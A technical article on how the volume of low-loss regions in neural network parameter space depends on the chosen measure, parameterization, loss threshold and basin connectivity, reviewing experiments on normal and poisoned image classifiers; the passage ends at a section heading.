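The quotient also requires choosing how to measure distance in the new space, which affects volumes much as the choice of normalization does. Miyagawa's construction excludes points that a symmetry leaves in place. If the symmetries include reordering neurons, this excludes networks with identical neurons, which are among the cases where the number of copies doesn't cancel.

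Both approaches remove only the symmetries we know about. For tanh networks, reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries under known conditions. ReLU networks can have others. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments suggest that hidden symmetries are more likely in deeper networks and less likely in wider ones. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026), which develops a method for learning symmetries automatically, still lists the existence and number of hidden symmetries as open questions.

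Weight decay makes volumes finite without requiring a list of symmetries. If we add the penalty ½c|θ|² to the loss, a point below the threshold T must satisfy |θ|² < 2T/c, so the whole region fits inside a ball. The penalty also favours solutions in which each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. It doesn't remove the copies made by reordering neurons, and the volume depends on c. In the two-parameter network, when c is small, dividing it by 100 makes the valley extend ten times further in both directions. This adds about 0.9 to the valley's area, an increase nearly four times the area of the whole star domain around (1,1). A Gaussian measure also makes volumes finite, but without changing the loss.

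## How volume depends on the measure and the parameterization

A region of parameter space has no size until we choose a measure, which specifies how much each part of the space counts. If the measure has density ρ, the size of a region S is

$$m(S)=\int_S \rho(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Lebesgue measure sets ρ to 1 everywhere. That looks neutral, but it depends on which numbers we use to describe a network. Suppose we replace the parameters θ with new ones, ψ = φ(θ), where φ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Every network keeps its function and its loss, and only its coordinates change. If J(θ) is the matrix of derivatives ∂ψ_i/∂θ_j, the region's ordinary volume in the new coordinates is

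$$\operatorname{vol}_\psi(S)=\int_S |\det J(\theta)|\,d\theta$$

If det J is constant, as it is when we double every parameter, all volumes change by the same factor and their ratios stay the same. If det J varies across parameter space, the ratios can change.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes such a change of coordinates from a symmetry. A symmetry moves a network to another point in the same parameter space, while a reparameterization describes the same network in different coordinates.

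### A comparison that reverses

In a model with a single positive parameter θ, solution A could be the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 and solution B the interval from 1.0 to 1.3. B is then three times as wide as A. In the coordinate ψ = ln θ, A has a width of ln 2 = 0.693 and B has a width of ln 1.3 = 0.262, so A is 2.6 times as wide as B. With 1,000 independent parameters like this one, B's volume is 10^477 times A's in the original coordinates, but A's volume is 10^422 times B's in the logarithmic coordinates.

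Kristiadi and colleagues note that logarithmic coordinates are a common choice for variances, which have to stay positive. With square roots instead, B would still be ahead, but only by a factor of 10^29.

The two coordinate systems give the same sizes if we transform the density along with the coordinates. A uniform density in θ becomes a density of e^ψ in logarithmic coordinates, and with that weighting A again has size 0.1 and B has size 0.3. So the measure determines the ranking, and coordinates matter only because "volume" usually means a uniform density in whichever coordinates people are using.

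Dinh and colleagues show how to favour any minimum we like. For a minimum at θ̂, they use the coordinate

$$\eta = \big(|\theta-\hat\theta|^2+b\big)^a(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

With a = −0.4 and b = 0.01, this transformation stretches the space at θ̂ by a factor of 6.3 and compresses it at a distance of 1 from θ̂ by a factor of about 5. If two narrow minima at those places had the same width before the transformation, their widths would differ by a factor of 30 after it.

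Weight normalization, a standard engineering choice that describes a weight vector by a length and a direction, also changes volumes. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a small network and computed its Laplace log marginal likelihood, which is the sum of a term for how well the network fits the data and other terms that include the volume estimated from the Hessian. Rewriting the same network with weight normalization left the fit term at −143.4 but lowered the sum of the other terms from −69.3 to −83.7, which reduces the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 1.8 million. The Hessian's determinant changed, and weight normalization also added parameters.

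### Candidate measures

Lebesgue measure is simple and, like plain gradient descent, treats equal changes in the stored weights as equal. But it gives many low-loss regions infinite volume, so Scherlis and Belrose switched to the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights.

In high dimension, almost all of that Gaussian's mass lies in a thin shell around the origin. For 269,722 weights with a standard deviation of σ, the shell's radius is about 519σ, with a spread of 0.7σ. Training can easily move the weights out of this shell. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), Li, Xu and colleagues found that when they trained a nine-layer image classifier without weight decay, its weight vector grew steadily longer throughout training.

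Leaving the shell is expensive. Scherlis and Belrose derive how much information it takes to describe a network drawn uniformly from a region A to someone who knows the initialization distribution. In nats, it is

$$-\ln\lambda(A)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\theta\in A}\big[\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\theta\big]+\text{constant}$$

where λ(A) is the Lebesgue volume and Σ is the covariance matrix of the initial weights. The second term penalizes large weights. With 269,722 parameters, weights 10% larger than their initial scale cost 12,300 orders of magnitude compared with weights still at that scale. A region would have to be 11% wider in every direction to make up for it.

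Because batch normalization makes the scale of most weights irrelevant, this penalty can depend little on what a network has learned. Li and colleagues found that training with small batches gave larger weights than training with large batches when they used no weight decay, but smaller weights when they used it.

We could instead match the Gaussian to the size of the trained weights. If both networks share one Gaussian, the penalty still depends on σ. Raising σ by 10% to match the larger network in the example only reduces its penalty from 12,300 to about 10,200 orders of magnitude. If each network gets its own Gaussian, the penalty disappears, but we are then comparing sizes under two different measures. Either way, the result is no longer the probability that random initial weights land in the region.

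The Fisher information defines a measure that doesn't depend on the coordinates. The Fisher matrix F(θ) is the Hessian of the KL divergence between a network's predictions and those of its neighbours, so it measures how quickly behaviour changes as the parameters move. The corresponding volume is

$$V_F(S)=\int_S\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Changing coordinates divides √det F by |det J| and multiplies ordinary volume by |det J|, so their product is unchanged. Statisticians call the normalized version of this measure the Jeffreys prior.

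The Fisher volume of the intervals A and B depends on the parameter's role in the distribution. If θ is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, F is 1 and B is three times as large as A. If θ is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, F is 2/θ² and the Fisher length of an interval from a to b is √2 ln(b/a), so A is 2.6 times as large as B. The table compares the candidates on this example.

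| Measure | Larger solution, per parameter | Ratio with 1,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lebesgue | B, by a factor of 3.0 | 10^477 |
| Lebesgue in logarithmic coordinates | A, by 2.6 | 10^422 |
| Gaussian centred on 0, standard deviation 1 | B, by 1.6 | 10^196 |
| Gaussian centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 | A, by 4.2 | 10^624 |
| Separate Gaussians, standard deviations 0.15 for A and 1.15 for B | A, by 2.6 | 10^407 |
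| Fisher, if θ is a mean | B, by 3.0 | 10^477 |
| Fisher, if θ is a standard deviation | A, by 2.6 | 10^422 |

### Why the Fisher volume doesn't settle it

In an over-parameterized network, some directions don't change the behaviour at all. As Kristiadi and colleagues point out, the Fisher matrix is then singular, so its determinant is zero and so is every Fisher volume. This already happens in the two-parameter network with loss (ab−1)². If we again treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix is

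$$F=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0. The low-loss strip around ab = 1 has infinite Lebesgue area and zero Fisher area.

The usual repair is again damping, which adds a small constant c to the diagonal. The determinant becomes c(a² + b²) + c². For small c, the strip's area is about √c times its width in units of the output ab, times the valley's length in units of the weights. The area therefore depends on the choice of coordinates again, through the length along the flat direction.

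Volume also depends on directions that barely affect the network's output. *Far from Asymptopia* (2023) treats two parameter settings as distinguishable by an experiment if their Fisher distance is greater than about 1. Shorter dimensions have no effect on what an experiment could distinguish, but the paper warns that they still multiply the volume. If two regions are otherwise alike, but one has a length of 0.02 in each of 1,000 such dimensions and the other has 0.01, the first has about 10^301 times the volume, even though no experiment could detect the difference in length.

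Even where F is invertible, the Fisher volume is useless for comparing small regions of similar behaviour. Since F is the Hessian of the KL divergence, the curvature formula gives such a region an ordinary volume of ω_n(2ε)^(n/2)/√det F at a threshold ε. Multiplying by √det F gives

$$V_F\approx\omega_n(2\epsilon)^{n/2}$$

which is the same for every network with n parameters. The Fisher measure removes exactly the differences in size that Scherlis and Belrose set out to measure.

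### Whether the measure has to be invariant

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that measures of flatness that change under rescaling cannot theoretically be related to generalization. Two parameter settings that compute the same function have the same test error, so a quantity that differs between them can't determine that error. Their remedy is to multiply a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights:

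$$\kappa=|w|^2\,\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where w contains the layer's weights and H is the Hessian for that layer alone. On the valley ab = 1 of the loss (ab−1)², the curvature for a is 2b², so κ = 2a²b² = 2 everywhere.

They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 nine times with each of 16 combinations of initialization and batch size. In the last hidden layer, κ had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between training and test error. When they rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25, the correlation between plain curvature and this gap became very weak, while κ did not change. Rescaling individual neurons does change κ, but they also define a measure that does not change under this rescaling.

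The rescaling test is a fair objection to plain curvature as a definition, but ordinary training doesn't produce networks with such badly mismatched layers. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that the flatness of a rescaled network quickly returned to a more typical value when they continued training it. A measure that changes under rescaling could therefore still be informative about trained networks.

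Zhang and colleagues prefer a global volume to flatness:

$$P(f)=\int \mathbf 1[\theta\text{ computes }f]\;\rho(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where ρ is the density of the initial weights and f is a function, defined by the labels it gives to the training and test inputs. P(f) adds up all the parameter settings that compute f, so rescaling one of them makes no difference. In their image classification experiments, log P(f) predicted test error more reliably than flatness did. Rescaling could not have affected this result, because P(f) has no anchor. But P(f) does depend on ρ, so invariance under symmetry doesn't remove the need to choose a measure.

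Scherlis and Belrose consider the parameterization part of what they want to explain. They compare regions of similar behaviour to the ellipses that cartographers draw to show how a map distorts areas. A network architecture gives some functions much more parameter space than others, and they view this distortion as the architecture's inductive bias. A measure that corrected for the distortion would therefore leave out the bias they want to explain.

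They suggest that this could also explain why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD. Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher matrix to measure step size by the change in the network's behaviour instead of the change in its weights. If Adam approximates natural gradient descent, it would partly undo the advantage of functions that occupy a lot of parameter space. Their experiments don't test this conjecture.

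Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the starting distribution matters in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They changed the prior over functions by moving networks between an ordered regime, where similar inputs get similar outputs, and a chaotic one, where they don't. For Boolean functions, the prior combined with an estimate of how well functions fit the data accurately predicted which functions SGD found, which a measure that ignored the change in the prior could not have done.

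Learning theory doesn't require the Fisher measure or any other particular one. Zhang and colleagues use a bound that holds for any probability distribution P̃ over functions chosen before seeing the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m training examples has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\tilde P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with P̃(f) = 10^−100 has an error rate of at most 23%. A distribution that assigns the same function only 10^−200 gives a bound of 46%. Both bounds are valid, but the first is more informative. On average, the bound is best when P̃ matches the learning algorithm's probability of finding each function. This favours the initialization distribution, provided training finds functions roughly in proportion to their initial volume.

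The initialization distribution has another advantage for the volume hypothesis, because it is the only measure under which the ratio of two regions' sizes always equals the relative odds of landing in them before training. Its weakness is that it concentrates in a thin shell. If training carries the weights far outside that shell, the initial probability of the final region may do little to explain how training got there.

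### Invariance without the Fisher matrix

In response to the demand for invariance, Kristiadi and colleagues argue that any measure is invariant if we transform it along with the coordinates. They start from a metric G(θ), a matrix that specifies the length of small moves at each point. The volume it defines is the integral of √det G, as in the Fisher case, and ordinary volume corresponds to G = I. The change of coordinates turns G into J^{−T}GJ^{−1}, so a metric that starts as the identity matrix generally becomes a different matrix. People get inconsistent answers because they leave the identity matrix out of their formulas and then forget to transform it.

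The same rule corrects curvature. Suppose a loss has a minimum at θ = 0.15 with curvature λ. In the coordinate ln θ, the curvature is 0.15²λ, which makes the minimum look flatter. But the metric also changes from 1 to 0.15², so G⁻¹H is λ in both coordinate systems. In general, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum don't depend on the coordinates.

This answers the objection that a change of coordinates can alter volumes arbitrarily, but it doesn't determine the metric. In the example with A and B, the metric G = 1 makes B three times as large as A, and the metric G = 1/θ² makes A 2.6 times as large as B. Both ratios hold in every coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues accept this, and argue that invariance should therefore not decide which metric to use.

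They also set symmetries aside. With G = I, the trace of G⁻¹H for the loss (ab−1)² is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function. Transforming the metric correctly does not remove this difference, because they are distinct points in every coordinate system.

One way to choose a metric is to take it from the optimizer. Gradient descent implies G = I, and Adam implies a metric based on its running average of squared gradients. Kristiadi and colleagues found that Adam reaches much sharper minima than SGD when sharpness is measured this way. But the optimizer's metric need not agree with the distribution of the initial weights, and the probability of ending at a solution depends on both.

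### The units of filter-normalized volumes

Filter normalization scales perturbations to the size of each network's own weights. Li and colleagues introduced it after comparing solutions trained with batches of 128 and 8,192 images. The small-batch solution looked flatter than the large-batch one without weight decay and sharper with it, although small batches gave better test results both times. In each case, the solution with larger weights looked flatter, because a move of fixed length changes large weights by a smaller percentage.

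They therefore rescale each filter d_j of a random direction to the length of the corresponding filter θ_j in the network:

$$d_j\leftarrow\frac{d_j}{|d_j|}\,|\theta_j|$$

With this scaling, the differences in sharpness became subtler and correlated well with test error. Fan and colleagues use a version that multiplies each random number by the filter's length without first dividing by |d_j|. They don't scale by individual weights because a weight of exactly zero would then never move, and the volume could look enormous.

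This scaling is harmless in a plot, but in a volume it changes the units. Let F_i be the length of the filter that contains weight i. Fan and colleagues' perturbations have the form θ + cDp, where p is a list of random normal numbers, D is the diagonal matrix of the F_i, and c sets the size of the move. If we base the radius on c, we get the volume V′ of the region after dividing every coordinate by its F_i. The change-of-variables formula then gives the ordinary volume as V = V′∏F_i, and for two networks A and B

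$$\log\frac{V_A}{V_B}=\log\frac{V'_A}{V'_B}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{F_i^A}{F_i^B}$$

The last term is the correction factor, which can be huge. In a network with 269,722 parameters, filters that are 9% longer in one solution than in the other contribute about 10,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues report a gap of at least that size between good and bad solutions on images of house numbers. They describe filter normalization as part of their sharpness measurements, and their volume formula has no correction factor. If they also applied filter normalization to the volumes, the gap in ordinary volume could be much larger or smaller than the one they report. They end by asking how to define volume correctly in a space where rescaling leaves networks unchanged.

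Using the distance actually moved as the radius doesn't avoid the problem, because the directions are no longer uniform. Without an importance weight, the estimate isn't even a reliable lower bound. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to the F_i, where half of the F_i equal 1 and half equal 2. The uncorrected estimate would typically be 48 orders of magnitude too high.

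We can still compare volumes computed without the correction factor, but under a different measure. Dividing by ∏F_i is nearly the same as using a density of |θ_j|^(−k) for each filter with k weights, as long as the region is small compared with the weights. Under this density, multiplying all the weights in a region by a constant doesn't change the region's size. For a single weight, the density is 1/θ, the same one behind the logarithmic coordinates. A's width is 0.67 times its midpoint and B's is 0.26 times its midpoint, so filter normalization would rank A first. Filter-normalized volume measures the percentage by which the weights can change, which is a sensible notion of robustness, but it is neither Lebesgue volume nor the probability that a random initialization lands in the region.

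The choice of units had a large effect in Fan and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits. The longest radius shrank roughly as D^α, where D is the number of training examples and α was −0.1835 with filter normalization and −0.0863 without it. Their network had about 235,000 parameters, so a thousandfold increase in data lowered the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude with normalization and 61,000 without it. The volume fell in both cases, but the drop in orders of magnitude was less than half as large without normalization.

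Filter normalization is one of several options. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) lists versions that scale by individual weights, filters, layers or the whole model. It reports that in some networks none of them stops the layers' outputs from exploding, because they limit how far the weights move but not how much the outputs change. It concludes that an optimal normalization is still missing.

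## Whether two solutions have separate basins to compare

Suppose everyone agreed on a measure. The claim that solution A has a larger basin than solution B, and that training therefore favours solutions like A, would still need four premises:

1. A and B lie in different basins.
2. Both basins have a finite size.
3. A's basin stays larger when arbitrary choices, such as the loss threshold, change.
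4. The two basins are typical enough of their kinds to show which kind takes up more space in total.

Many low-loss regions have infinite ordinary volume because of symmetry, so the second premise is false for them. Their size is finite if it is measured with a Gaussian measure instead. The other premises fail for different reasons.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

If a continuous path joins networks A and B and the loss never rises above the threshold along it, both networks lie in the same connected sublevel set. That set has one volume, so A and B have no separate basin volumes to compare. Researchers call the existence of such paths mode connectivity.

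In 2018, teams led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler both reported low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. Garipov's team fitted a simple curve between the two networks. Draxler's team started with a straight line between them, which often has high loss in the middle, and gradually bent it into regions of lower loss.

This evidence was weaker than it looked. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) found in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that the training script Garipov's team released uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. This doesn't establish which seeds Garipov's team used in 2018. The cosine similarity between matching layers of two networks trained from the same seed ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, compared with roughly zero for different seeds. When they fitted a curve between networks with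 different seeds, the training loss along it peaked above 1.15. Draxler's method gave peaks between 0.5 and 1.5 in four runs. For comparison, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 and a trained one about 0.01.

Tian and colleagues' method moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time, roughly in the order that data flows through them. After each small move, it rescales the weights, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks their spread. It then trains briefly until the loss is low again. On CIFAR-10, they connected at least ten pairs of networks for each of three architectures, keeping the training loss below 0.1 along each path. With more tuning and computation, they got the peak loss for ResNet-18 below 0.006. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the method to an image generator and to a small model that matches images with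 captions, connecting one pair of each.

Huang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues mostly measured volumes at a loss threshold of 0.1. At that threshold, two solutions joined by a path whose loss peaks at 0.006 lie in one connected region, so the first premise fails for the full sublevel set of networks like these. The two solutions could still lie in separate regions at thresholds below 0.006. The path could also be a narrow passage between two large parts of the same region, but comparing those parts would require deciding where each one ends.

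These paths join ordinary solutions, whereas the volume hypothesis mainly compares ordinary solutions with ones that generalize badly. Evidence about solutions that generalize badly comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize much later. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. It reached 100% training accuracy after about 1,000 passes through the data, with a training loss near 0.002. The loss then fell to about 0.0002, with some oscillation, as validation accuracy rose to nearly 99%. The network went from memorizing to generalizing with no lasting rise in training loss, which suggests that one low-loss region can contain both kinds of solution. Poisoned minima could still lie in a separate region, since neither team tried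 to connect one to an ordinary solution.

### Straight lines after reordering neurons

For star domains, straight lines matter more than curved paths. If the loss stays below the threshold on the straight line between two solutions, each lies in the other's star domain. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that researchers widely take such a line as a sign that the two solutions share a basin.

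Independently trained networks usually fail this test, partly because equivalent neurons end up in different positions. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering one network's neurons would usually remove the barrier. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then developed Git Re-Basin, which searches for an order that makes the two sets of weights match. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) credits this approach with nearly eliminating the barrier between ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

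*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a stronger form of the conjecture, in which all independently trained solutions lie in one approximately convex basin after suitable reordering. If that basin were exactly convex, the star domain around every solution would be the whole basin. Reordering doesn't change volumes, so all the solutions would have equal local volumes, and any measured differences would be estimator errors.

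The evidence for this stronger form is limited. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, cite reports that the method needs very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 widened 32 times. They also found that widening alone makes a low-loss straight line much more likely, so reordering is only part of the explanation. Connections get worse with depth. A convex basin would also require a single consistent reordering of all the networks, but Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, point to a 2024 result by Sharma and colleagues that aligning every pair doesn't guarantee this. Even if every tested pair connected, that would only test the places where training ends, which may be a tiny part of the region.

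### Theorems about wide networks

Theorems about connected sublevel sets apply to every solution below the loss threshold, including poisoned minima. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that every sublevel set is connected and unbounded under certain conditions, including linearly independent training inputs and hidden layers that narrow towards the output. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) shows that a first hidden layer of N + 1 neurons is enough for connectivity with N distinct training examples, if the other conditions hold. With only N neurons, the sets can be disconnected.

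For CIFAR-10, this would require a layer of 50,001 neurons, far more than typical networks have. But some volume measurements use very little data. Fan and colleagues compared digit classifiers that had 256 neurons in the first hidden layer and a training set of 60 examples. These classifiers easily meet the width condition, though not necessarily the others.

Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, bounds how far the loss must rise above the threshold on the best path between any two points in a sublevel set. The networks have one hidden layer of m neurons, a limit on their incoming weights and a penalty on their outgoing ones. For n inputs, the bound shrinks like

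$$m^{-1/(n-1)}$$

With 784 inputs, halving the bound takes about 10^236 times as many neurons, so the bound gives no practical guarantee for images. Actual barriers can be much smaller. In Baturin's main experiment, the extra loss was at most 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ across 720 pairs of trained networks with at least 16 hidden neurons.

A connected low-loss region can still contain many basins of attraction. Baturin cites work by Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino showing that gradient flow in shallow ReLU networks stays on surfaces that can have several disconnected pieces. Descent may then be unable to reach one solution from another, even though a low-loss path joins them. Connectivity is therefore an objection to comparing full low-loss volumes, but not to comparing how many starting points lead to each solution.

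### Rankings that reverse with the threshold

Changing the threshold cannot reorder two purely quadratic minima that have zero loss and curve in every direction, but the ranking can reverse if the curvature changes with distance. Let basin B have a curvature of 10 in every direction, and let basin A have a curvature of 100 near the minimum and 1 further out, like a pit in the middle of a wide bowl. At distance r from the minimum, the losses are

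$$L_B(r)=5r^2,\qquad L_A(r)=\begin{cases}50r^2 & \text{if } r^2\le 0.001\\[2pt] 0.05+\tfrac12(r^2-0.001) & \text{if } r^2>0.001\end{cases}$$

In 1,000 dimensions, the comparison depends entirely on the threshold:

| Loss threshold | Radius of A | Radius of B | Larger volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.045 | B, by a factor of 10^500 |
| 0.055 | 0.105 | 0.105 | Equal |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.141 | A, by a factor of 10^352 |

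The ranking can also reverse as the threshold rises if one minimum has a higher loss than the other. Suppose A has a curvature of 1 everywhere and a minimum loss of 0.0095. Then B is larger by a factor of about 10^150 at a threshold of 0.01, but A is larger by a factor of about 10^478 at 0.1.

Experimenters have checked for such reversals. Huang and colleagues plotted volume against test accuracy at several thresholds and found a strong correlation each time. Fan and colleagues found the same trends after cutting the threshold tenfold, but the sizes of the differences changed a lot. In their digit classifier, increasing the training data a thousandfold reduced the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude at the original threshold and about 187,000 at the lower one. On the two-spirals problem, where the ranking was already sensitive to the threshold, it was hard to get some networks to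 the lowest thresholds, which made the volume estimates noisier.

Very low thresholds can also produce false support for the hypothesis. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶ nats, rounding errors in Scherlis and Belrose's experiments made the poisoned network's estimated volume suddenly collapse.

The rankings on image data therefore look stable over the thresholds people have tried, at least as far as random rays can show.

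### Many small basins against one large one

Suppose there are N_G separate basins that generalize well, with average volume v_G, and N_B that generalize badly, with average volume v_B. The ratio of the total volumes is

$$\frac{V_G}{V_B}=\frac{N_G}{N_B}\cdot\frac{v_G}{v_B}$$

Measuring individual basins gives information only about the second factor.

The first factor can be extreme, because there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. On house-number images, Huang and colleagues measured a gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude between the volumes of good and bad basins. The standard test set has 26,032 images in ten classes, so there are 10^26,032 ways to label it, nearly all of them with accuracy close to chance. Only about 10^2,200 labelings are at least 97% correct. If every labeling had one basin that fits the training data, the bad basins would outnumber the good ones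 by a factor of more than 10^23,000, which a size advantage of 10^10,000 would be far too small to offset. Nobody knows how many of these labelings the network can produce while fitting the training data, so this doesn't show that bad basins take up more volume in total. It shows only that a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between individual basins isn't enough to conclude that good ones do.

Fan and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend the volume hypothesis. On the two-spirals problem and on modular arithmetic, training on the larger datasets sometimes found minima with smaller volumes than others in the same landscape. They suggest that these smaller minima may be so numerous that their total volume is larger. In support, they note that volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. But they didn't count the minima, and without a count this explanation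 makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because any small basin could be one of many, while a large one would be taken as support.

We could infer the numbers from how often training finds each kind of solution, but that would assume that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, which the measurements are partly meant to test.

If all the solutions lie in one connected region, there are no separate basins to count, but we can still ask how many star domains would cover the region. Suppose the solutions form a surface with 10,000 dimensions, and each star domain spans only half of the surface's length in every dimension before the surface bends away. Covering the surface would take roughly 2^10,000, or 10^3,010, star domains. We cannot infer this number from one local volume.

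The softer claim that Scherlis and Belrose favour doesn't require separate basins. Their formula compares any two non-overlapping regions of low training loss, even if they are parts of one connected region, so we can divide that region by test accuracy instead of looking for barriers. But we must then estimate the total volume of each part, which requires methods, such as random guessing, that don't start from a single trained network.

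### What a local volume still measures

Fan and colleagues defend using local volume because test loss varies too much across the full region, and their argument applies here too. They give grokking as an example, and Tian and colleagues saw the test loss rise along a path between two ResNet-18 networks while the training loss stayed low. A single volume for the whole region would give little information about how either network generalizes.

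A star domain is still well defined in a connected region, because the anchor, the threshold and the measure fully determine its volume, but that volume depends on the anchor's position. For example, two strips, each 10 units long and 1 wide, can overlap at their ends to form an L with an area of 19. Straight lines within the L reach all of it from the corner, but only an area of about 10 from the far end of one strip, even though each of these points is in the other's star domain.

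Local volume under a uniform measure therefore describes the surroundings of one network. Two networks can have different local volumes with no barrier between them, so local volume is not the size of one of several separate basins where training could end up. It is still a reasonable measure of robustness, and it may well correlate with generalization.

Defining the regions by behaviour can make them separate again. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average KL divergence between two networks is below 0.01 nats, the average total variation distance between their predictions is less than about 0.071. This distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely incompatible ones. If a network belonged to the behavioural regions of both A and B, the distance between A and B would be at most about 0.14. Two networks that confidently disagree on a fifth of the images differ by more than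 this, so their regions cannot overlap, even if a low-loss path joins the two networks.

Two networks' regions can be separated only by measuring them on inputs where the networks disagree. A poisoned network and an ordinary one behave almost identically on the clean training images, so their regions may overlap when measured on those images.

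## Measured basin sizes of networks that generalize and networks that memorize

Poisoned networks, which are trained to give wrong answers on extra examples, have smaller local volumes than normally trained ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But networks trained on extra examples with correct labels also have smaller volumes than normally trained ones, and they generalize better. So local volume isn't simply a measure of how well a network generalizes, and it is unclear how much, if any, of the poisoned networks' smaller volume is due to poor generalization.

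### Teaching a network to be wrong

Huang and colleagues produced poisoned minima by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_\theta(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}-\log\big[1-p_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Here D_t is the training set, and D_p is a poison set of extra examples from the same source. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each batch. The second term is lower when the network gets poison examples wrong. A poison example's loss is 2.3 if the network gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 if the network gives it a probability of 0.1. A network with enough parameters can make both terms small, so it fits the training set but fails on new examples.

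SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, suits this method because it comes with 531,000 extra images. Huang and colleagues trained a normal and a poisoned network from the same initial weights and with the same settings except β. Both classified every training image correctly, but the normal network scored 97.1% on the test images and the poisoned one 28.2%.

They varied β to obtain networks with a range of test accuracies. They repeated the training ten times on the two-spirals problem and four times on SVHN, and measured each network's radii in 3,000 random directions at a loss threshold of 0.1. Networks with lower test accuracy had shorter radii. On SVHN, the volumes of good and bad basins differed by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

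The difference in width behind this figure may be small. Huang and colleagues don't give the number of parameters in the SVHN network. If it had 269,722, like their CIFAR-10 network, the good basin's longest sampled radius would only need to be about 9% longer. For a standard ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, a difference of 0.2% would be enough.

Their plots of the two-spirals problem suggest why the radii differ. The normal network's decision boundary, the line where its predicted label changes, is far from the training points. The poisoned network's boundary passes close to many of them, and some lie in small regions surrounded by the other label. A small change in the weights shifts the boundary and misclassifies these points.

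Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment without poison. They arranged red and blue points in rings and trained networks to separate them. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, training found a circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, a circle could still separate the colours, but only by passing very close to all the points on both inner rings. Training instead found a boundary that picked out individual red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. They show only two such networks and report no volumes, but the experiment is still a useful test of the hypothesis, because nobody rewarded the networks for wrong answers and training missed the simple solution once it became sharp.

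Fan and colleagues extended the poisoning experiments to 6,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Adding poisoned examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to noticeably shrink the volume. The only exceptions were some CIFAR-10 networks trained with very few poisoned examples. Fan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to low test accuracy and errors in the estimates.

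### Volume falls as a network learns

Scherlis and Belrose poisoned a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, it had a smaller local volume on held-out images than a normal network. Its volume was also smaller when they measured the KL divergence on clean training images, where the two networks behave almost identically. Their method therefore detected the difference without using any poisoned examples.

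But for much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison images also diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison term only slowed learning at first, since the network initially had a higher loss on all three sets of images. Its volume therefore fell more slowly until the network began to overfit.

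The volume of the language model Pythia 31M also decreased during training as the model got better at predicting text, rapidly at first and then smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted this, because they interpret a small volume as a large amount of information in the network. On that view, the poisoned classifier has a smaller volume than the normal one because it has learned more, even though part of what it has learned is wrong.

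Some of these changes may come from their Gaussian measure, which assigns lower density to larger weights. For 3.4 million weights near their initial scale, 1% growth lowers the measured volume by nearly 15,000 orders of magnitude, even if the region's ordinary volume doesn't change. Scherlis and Belrose don't report how much of the fall came from larger weights and how much from a narrower region.

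### More correct data also gives smaller volumes

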